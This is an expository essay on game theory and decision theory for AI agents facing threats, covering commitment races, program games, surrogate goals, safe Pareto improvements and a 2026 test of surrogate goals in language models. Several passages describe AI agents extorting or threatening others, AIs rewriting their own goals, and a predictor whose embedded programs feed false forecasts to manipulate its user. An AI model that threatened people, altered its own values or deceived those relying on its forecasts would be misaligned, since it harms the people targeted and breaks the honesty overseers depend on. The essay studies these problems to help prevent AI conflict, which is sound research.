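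In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One draws the line at the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other draws it at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

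The two rules often agree, but it is easy to construct a case where they don't. Suppose the AIs divide 100 units of something, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two-thirds of the most it could gain, which is about 66.7 for the first and 33.3 for the second. If the first AI is committed to its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second to its Nash share, their claims add up to about 116.7, so they fight even though each meant only to defend itself.

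One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo replies that people cannot bind themselves for life at will, but an AI could by altering its code. He adds that others may find an AI's commitments easier to believe and may find it harder to retaliate against an AI. Another objection is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming. The title of an April 2025 forum post calls commitment races "a technical problem ASI can easily solve" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Kokotajlo's answer to this kind of optimism is that agents come under pressure to commit before they are as wise as they will become.

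Kokotajlo is right that later intelligence cannot undo a binding commitment. But committing early brings an advantage only if other agents can detect the commitment and will adapt to it. An AI that secretly commits to demanding 80 will get nothing when it meets agents that ask for 50. It would have to be clever enough to make its commitment legible to strangers but still fail to see that they may be doing the same. This is possible, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. He also says that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

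### Programs that read each other

These clashes might disappear if each side could see exactly how the other decides. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such games could model AI agents, transparent institutions, or language models whose prompts serve as the programs.

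In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. So cooperation is an equilibrium even between selfish players who play only once.

In the demand game, the players can split the 100 evenly if both submit this program:

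*If the other program has the same text as this one, demand 50. Otherwise demand 100.*

Two copies of the program get 50 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program demands 100 and the first player gets nothing. Neither can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

The first player can enforce a split of 80 to 20 with a different pair. The first player's program is:

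*If the other program consists only of the line "Demand 20", demand 80. Otherwise demand 100.*

The second player's program is:

*Demand 20.*

This pair of programs is also an equilibrium. If the second player submits a different program, the first program demands 100 and the second player gets nothing instead of 20. If the first player submits a different program, the second program still demands 20, so the first player cannot get more than 80.

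Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind. As Cooper and colleagues state it, players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of independently chosen strategies produces those payoffs and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst against it. In the demand game, a player cannot guarantee itself anything, because the other can always demand 100, so players can also reach a split of 99 to 1 in equilibrium.

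In the demand game, uneven splits are equilibria even if the programs can't read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, letting programs read each other's code creates new uneven equilibria. Suppose both players submit the same program, which defects if the other program's text differs from its own. If the texts match, the first player's copy defects 40% of the time and the second player's copy always cooperates. The first player then averages 2.4 and the second averages 1.2. The second player would prefer the 2 from mutual cooperation, but would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

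The theorem also allows blackmail. The Countess can submit "pay", and the Baron can submit a program that keeps silent if hers consists only of "pay" and otherwise reveals the affair. She gets −10, and any other program would get her −100 at best. He gets 10, the most he can get in this game. But "never pay" and "always keep silent" are also a program equilibrium, in which each player gets 0. Mutual prediction therefore does not rule out extortion. The people submitting the programs still have to settle on an equilibrium, and whoever can show the other a finished program first has the same advantage as before.

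### Programs that do not have to match

Equilibria that depend on programs having identical text are very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. In the demand game, two programmers who both want an even split but write their programs differently will get nothing, because each program will demand 100.

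One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their texts differ, by reasoning similar to the argument from Payor's lemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that the different proof-based designs are also compatible with each other. However, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

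In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving things about it. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it, and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another one, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating anything, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, a chain contains 19 simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates without simulating and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.1, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

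This doesn't require identical code or any insight into how the opponent reasons, but it works badly with three players. If each program simulates two others with probability 95%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end.

Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent would stop the explosion, but a program then can't always distinguish unprovoked defection from punishment. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the second and third players can each cooperate or defect, and the first player can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. Everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. To deter the second player from defecting, the third must defect in response and the first must take 3 from the second, which leaves the second with 5. If the first player's program simulates only the second player and the second defects, the program can't determine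 whether the second started it or was punishing the third.

They solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines each program's round in an imaginary repeated game. In the first round, a program acts immediately. In a later round, it simulates how all the programs would play in the earlier rounds and responds to what each one did. The simulations always move towards the first round, so they end.

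With shared randomness, these programs can reach any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the worst the others could impose. These payoffs include cooperative outcomes, but also the split of 80 to 20. Making the programs more robust stops accidental differences in wording from mattering, but it again allows nearly the whole range of extortionate deals. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem, but nothing suggests that the equilibria they miss are the unfair ones.

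### Conditional commitments and second thoughts

An agent can choose its conditions so that the other side gains nothing by racing to commit. In the demand game, an agent that waits could accept 20 from a committed opponent 62% of the time and otherwise insist on 50. An opponent committed to 80 would then average 49.6, less than the 50 it would get by waiting. This is Yudkowsky's rule for low offers in the ultimatum game. Under this rule, the agent does worse against an opponent that commits anyway, averaging 12.4 instead of the 20 it would get by always accepting.

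The same approach works against the blackmailer who threatens everyone. If targets refuse one letter in a thousand at random, she collects $999 and loses $1,000 per letter on average, so she has no reason to send any. A target who still gets a letter loses $1,999 on average, about twice as much as one who always pays, which seems acceptable if the policy stops the letters. But the policy deters only a blackmailer who learns of it before she binds herself, and in bargaining it requires the two sides to have similar views of what is fair.

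Agents could also agree that no commitment binds until a fixed period has passed, and that anyone may withdraw during that period after seeing what the others have announced. Two agents that had both announced 80 could then back down. But an agent able to bind itself outside the arrangement has a reason to do so, since its opponents would still be free to yield.

Another remedy applies to agents that have already committed themselves. An ordinary updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting point, even if it overlooked something important. Under what some writers call open-minded updatelessness, an agent that becomes aware of an overlooked possibility follows the policy it would have chosen at the start if it had known of that possibility. The AI committed to the Nash solution might never have considered that a well-meaning stranger could use another rule. Once it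 did, it could conclude that it would have chosen a policy of compromising with such strangers, and so avoid the war.

The agent must reconsider only when it learns of a possibility it had never thought of, not when it learns a fact it had merely been unsure about. If it reconsidered on learning that its opponent had already demanded 80, it would give in like any other agent that updates, and opponents would learn to commit first. But the distinction is often unclear, and a clever opponent could present a threat as a new idea. Both AIs also need to be willing to reconsider in this way, because if only one is, it may make all the concessions.

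## How could an agent be built so that predicting it gives no reason to threaten it?

A threatener who predicts well picks targets that will give in. A designer can therefore protect an agent by making it disposed to refuse, or by keeping others from finding out how it will respond. To make it refuse, the designer can have it choose whole policies, commit itself in advance, or dislike giving in. If someone threatens the agent anyway, a surrogate goal can direct the threat at something that does not matter.

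### Four designs

An agent that chooses policies as FDT does refuses blackmailers who predict it accurately enough. Nobody has to foresee the threat, because the agent works out its response when the threat arrives. But it has to know how much the blackmailer's prediction depends on its decision function, and nobody yet has a general way to measure that. An agent that gets this wrong will either pay a blackmailer it could have deterred or defy one who would have threatened it anyway.

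A causal agent can get similar protection by committing to refuse before anyone predicts its behaviour. Topper points out that commitments usually cost something, so a causal agent must pay to limit its options, while an FDT agent gets the benefit for free. The cost matters most when threats are rare. If blackmailers notice only one agent in a hundred, and the commitment would save a noticed agent $1,000, it is worth $10 in advance, so a causal agent won't pay $50 for it. A causal agent also can't protect itself from people who rely on old copies of its code, and hurrying to commit first may draw it into a commitment race.

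Schwarz would change the agent's preferences instead. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests that a victim with enough pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit to her. CDT then recommends refusing, because refusing best satisfies the victim's own preferences. Similarly, if two clones can each confess to a crime or stay silent, and each cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, then by her own preferences staying silent is at least as good as confessing, whatever the other does. He concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

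It is hard to give the agent the right amount of pride. An agent that would lose $1,000,000 by refusing and $1,000 by paying refuses only if it minds yielding more than losing another $999,000. If its pride is only just strong enough for that, a blackmailer who threatens $2,000,000 of damage will still get her money. The designer could make the pride outweigh any harm, but the agent would then also refuse blackmailers it cannot deter. If a blackmailer mistakes 1% of refusers for payers, the proud agent loses $10,000 on average (1% of $1,000,000), while an FDT agent pays $1,000. The agent also has to distinguish a blackmailer from a driver who charges for a rescue, or it will refuse to pay the driver and be left in the desert.

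In the fourth design, the agent keeps its code and past conduct secret, so others can only guess its answer from what agents in general do. A threatener then makes a threat if she expects to gain more from agents who pay than she loses by carrying it out against those who refuse. The mechanical blackmailer, who has $1,000,000 to lose, would need more than 99.9% of agents to pay. Someone who demands $1,000 and would spend only $100 on carrying out the threat needs just over 9% of them to pay. Secrecy therefore deters only threats that are expensive to carry out.

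Secrecy can also arouse suspicion. Agents that refuse threats have a reason to show it, and once they do, threateners will suspect that agents that stay secretive would give in. A secretive agent also misses good deals, since the driver in the desert will not trust a passenger she cannot read. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a related trade-off for AIs that can verify each other's source code. This ability might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but it could also let the AIs verify cooperative commitments.

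| Design | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses policies as FDT does | A way to tell how far each forecast depends on its decision function | It misjudges the dependence and pays or defies the wrong threatener |
| Causal agent with commitments | A visible commitment, made before the forecast | It meets a threat it did not foresee, a predictor with its old code, or a rival commitment |
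| Causal agent that hates yielding | Pride of the right strength, and a way to recognise threats | It yields to larger threats, or refuses ones it cannot deter |
| Secretive agent | Code and history that nobody can read | It attracts cheap threats and suspicion, and loses good deals |

A designer can combine these approaches. Pride looks like the most practical starting point against human blackmailers, because the agent doesn't have to work out what depends on its decision function. An agent that has had pride from the start is also safe from predictors who use old copies of its code.

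### FDT in an evolving population

Topper's 2020 model compares FDT agents with plain causal agents, which have no commitments, pride or secrets. In the first of its three games, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player 1. At the start, a third are causal agents, which always defect; a third always cooperate; and a third follow FDT. Each agent gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% get a new type at random.

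The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent, because the same function is likely to determine both moves only in that case. In the first generation, the FDT agents average 6.8, the causal agents 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. The FDT agents go on to dominate the population. They also dominate when causal agents start with a large majority, but not if Topper switches off the random changes of type. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do no better than causal agents. They start to win at about 65%.

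The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes worth 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. FDT agents spread so fast that within 200 generations, a population that started with only causal agents reaches the same state as one that started evenly split. Topper then randomly chose the payoffs and a predictor accuracy above 50%, and FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs.

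In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average guess. The population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% causal agents. Topper admits that the causal agents reason rather shallowly here, since they ignore each other's guesses when choosing their own.

None of these games involves a threat. The second rewards agents for being predictably willing to give something up. Refusing blackmail requires the same willingness, so agents that refuse would probably do better in a game with an accurate blackmailer. But if blackmailers could die out too, they would become rare once most agents refused. Agents that pay would then be at little disadvantage and could spread again. The model also measures success by average payoffs across everyone the predictor considers, the measure Schwarz disputes, and it leaves out the proud causal agent he would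 build.

### Surrogate goals

Threateners sometimes fail to predict that an agent will refuse, and then carry out the threat. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a way to make that outcome harmless. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, he makes a useless sphere and she stays alive.

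Suppose threateners carry out 5% of their threats, and each one they carry out does Alice harm of 100, so her expected loss from this harm is 5 per threat. If every threat is aimed at the sphere, that loss falls to 0 by her original standards but is still 5 by her new ones. She has to respond to the new threats as she would have to the old ones, so she hands over as much money as before and Bob does as well as before. A policy of refusing would protect her money too, but it would give threateners a reason to punish her to discourage such policies. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before a policy of refusing, so that any such punishment is aimed at something harmless.

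People would find it hard to change their goals like this, so Baumann thinks advanced AI systems are more likely than people to use the method. He sets out several conditions for it to work.

The surrogate goal must not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of that exact size practically never occur, so Alice can otherwise live as before. She could also care only about spheres made to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.

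The surrogate must also be separate from what the agent really values. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could attack both goals with one death threat. Even with the sphere as her surrogate, he might add a death threat to increase the pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests making her dislike larger spheres more, so that Bob could threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

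Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. Once she has changed, she has a reason to hide the change, because people who know about the sphere can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. An AI could have the surrogate goal from the start, and others might verify this by running a faithful simulation of the AI.

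Finally, the new threat should be about as attractive to threateners as the old one. This is difficult to arrange when only they know how much they would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this problem as one of two key obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models it mathematically. Suppose any threatener would lose 50 units of utility by making the sphere. Half of them would lose 20 by carrying out a death threat, and the other half would lose 80 because they fear the police more. Those who would lose 20 still threaten Alice's life. The others switch to the sphere and may threaten her more often, since they now lose 30 less by following through. If she picks a surrogate for which every threatener would lose less than 20, they all switch, but each of them then loses less by carrying out a threat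 against her than before.

A threatener with many victims may also keep threatening the original goal because he wants to frighten people who have no surrogate goals, and a threat involving a platinum sphere will not frighten them.

More problems arise when many agents adopt surrogate goals. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. If each relative picks a different surrogate, a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. Baumann suggests that agents with similar goals should choose similar surrogates, but he does not know how they would coordinate or whether each would want to.

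Baumann reports an objection from Yudkowsky, who had considered the same idea as a protection against an AI that pursues the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky argued that the changed agent would not want to stay as it is, because it now really cares about spheres and so has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal or to delete the goal. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, although he isn't sure how to build this in. A UDT agent would not need to change its goals. It would treat threats about spheres as serious if that were the best policy for staying alive. It would then pay Bob to prevent something it does not care about, and philosophers who think an agent should pay $100 to avoid a bomb it can see will probably find this as irrational as burning to save the $100.

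### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a representative decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or to use the army only to defend existing territory.

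| | Other country demands | Other country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both representatives demand the desert, their countries fight a devastating war. They could also make or drop their demands without raising an army, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, so each representative does better with an army whatever the other does.

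The countries can agree to new instructions that require both representatives to do without an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. To the representatives, the new game has the same payoffs as the table, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, the countries now have a harmless dispute instead.

In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one case out of 16. Each country's average payoff is then 0.75 under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones. To know that the change cannot hurt it, each country only has to assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only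 if the other gives the matching one, because otherwise one of them could keep its army and invade.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for more such changes by letting players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or bet with outsiders. They illustrate the bets with Chicken. If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

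The drivers agree never to crash and to write down their moves instead of driving. Beforehand, they sell a contract that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare". In that case the drivers also choose an outcome worth 6 in total, so after paying the holder each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash. Writing "dare" is therefore as risky as daring on the road. In the equilibrium where each driver dares one time in six, both dare in one case out of 36, so the contract is worth about 0.67. If a buyer pays that much, the drivers' combined average rises from 5.33 to 6. The scheme assumes that the drivers cannot commit to their written moves before the sale, and that the buyer cannot influence them afterwards.

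Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for safe improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Safe improvements were much more common, and players gained more from them, when players could pay each other as well as write down moves. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they allow any split of the gains.

All these agreements rely on the players keeping their promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game, such as "disarmament", a promise not to use certain moves.

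Even with reliable promises, players who expect a safe improvement may change how they play. In the demand game with 100 to divide, 60% of agents commit themselves to 80, and each agent averages 32. Suppose two committed agents who meet now get 20 each instead of nothing. For any fixed pair of strategies, this leaves both agents at least as well off. But an agent facing a committed opponent now gets 20 whether it commits or waits, and committing against an opponent that waits still gets it 80 instead of 50. Committing is therefore the better choice, so every agent commits and gets 20, down from an average of 32.

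A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives this as one reason an agent might refuse to take part. Others might also demand more without joining the arrangement, or insist on a different improvement. A natural answer to the problem in the demand game is to offer the 20 only to opponents who would have demanded just as much without the offer. The agents then have to verify what their opponents would have done in a situation that never arose.

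Programs that read each other's code might be built this way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate" by working out what their default versions would have done and, if the result would be wasteful, replacing it with one that is better for both sides. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, AIs whose talks have failed simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.

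The agenda also argues that an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that fixes its demands first and then hands them to a successor with a surrogate goal has little to fear from threats aimed at that goal, so it may demand too much. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. A war might then leave no humans to give approval.

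### Tests with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The method works if the model gives in to the second threat as often as it originally gave in to the first.

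The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test this. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions that told the models to ignore pointless threats and made their responses to real ones more varied.

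They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh context;
- the same procedure with a model trained to do the rewriting;
- training a model directly on the responses it should give.

The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money might refuse more threats than before. The threatener would then have a reason to go back to threatening the owner's business.

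Direct training matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for direct training and over 10 for the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

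The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting. The test covers only the target's side, since no threatener chose between the two threats. It shows that a model can treat burning money like a real harm, but not that others would believe this and change their threats. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. They also point out that targets can do more than give in or refuse. For example, an owner could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but the equivalent response to burning money is unclear.

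The Center on Long-Term Risk has the informal impression, from its own experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a dataset on decision theory more broadly, with questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some of the questions have agreed answers, and decision theorists differ on others. Models that did better on the agreed questions tended to favour EDT on the others. A model's stated opinion may not predict how it would act under threat, but a model that really followed EDT would pay the mechanical blackmailer and the sender of the termite letter.

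### A forecaster inside the agent

An agent can also contain its own predictor, which forecasts events for the part that chooses what to do. If that part follows EDT, the predictor can steer its choices using only true forecasts.

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing each night, and a failure would cost the agent 1,000. The agent also has a button that costs 1 to press and has no effect on the machine. One evening the forecaster, which is never wrong, reports: "You will press the button, or the machine will fail tonight."

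An EDT agent reasons that if it does not press the button, the machine is certain to fail. If it presses, the chance of failure is still only 1%, and its expected loss is 11, including the loss from pressing itself. So it presses, which makes the report true. The forecaster can repeat the report every night, and the agent will press the button each time and gain nothing by it.

CDT and FDT agents do not press, just as they do not pay the sender of the termite letter. Because they do not press, the forecaster can truthfully make the report only on nights when the machine will fail.

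The problem arises because the forecaster can choose which truths to report. Rewarding it for accuracy would not solve this, since every report in the example is accurate. A designer could instead make it answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the machine will fail tonight. If the answer is no, even an EDT agent has no reason to press. This is harder when the events depend on what the agent does after reading the forecast, because more than one forecast might then come true if the forecaster made it.

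In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger way a forecaster might mislead its user. He considered an idealised universal predictor that combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs might simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone is using such a predictor and arrange for their universe to output correct predictions until an important decision came up, then a false one that served their own goals. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the true explanation of the data, the predictor would give it 1,024 times as much weight.

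One objection is that the program must also specify where in the simulated universe to read the predictions, which might take more bits than the simple laws save. The beings would also have to guess which predictor they were influencing and what its user cared about. Christiano answers that they could concentrate on the decisions that matter most, while the honest program gets no such advantage. It's hard to say whether this advantage outweighs the difficulties. A more practical objection is that no real forecaster can run whole universes, so the argument applies directly only to an ideal one. A real system could still contain a learned part with goals of its own, but that would be a fault in its training, and the designer could look for it without a theory of other universes.

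### Keeping the agent from making threats

An agent that nobody gains by threatening may still threaten others. Both FDT agents and causal agents make threats when doing so benefits them, so choosing a decision theory is not enough to prevent an agent from making threats.

Making the agent care about its targets may not be enough either. The earlier agent gains 1,000 if a person complies and loses 100 if it punishes her. She loses 300 by complying and 1,500 if punished, and she complies 90% of the time if the agent punishes refusals and 20% if it does not. If the agent cares about her losses exactly as much as its own, it expects 470 from punishing refusals and 140 from not punishing them, so it still threatens her. It stops only if it weights her losses more than about 1.9 times as heavily as its own.

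The designer could instead make the agent place no value on anything it gains by a threat. The agent in the example would then expect to lose 10 by threatening her and to gain 200 by leaving her alone. But the agent would have to recognise its own threats, and it could not tell threats from offers by their payoffs alone. Baumann suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

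A designer can tell whether an agent is making a threat more easily than the target can, because the target often has to guess what the agent would otherwise have done. The designer can run the agent in a copy of the situation where the target has nothing to give. If the agent leaves the target alone there but plans to harm her for refusing in the original situation, it is making a threat. This test would also classify an AI that enforces a pollution law by fining factories as making threats, so the designer would still have to decide which threats the agent may make.
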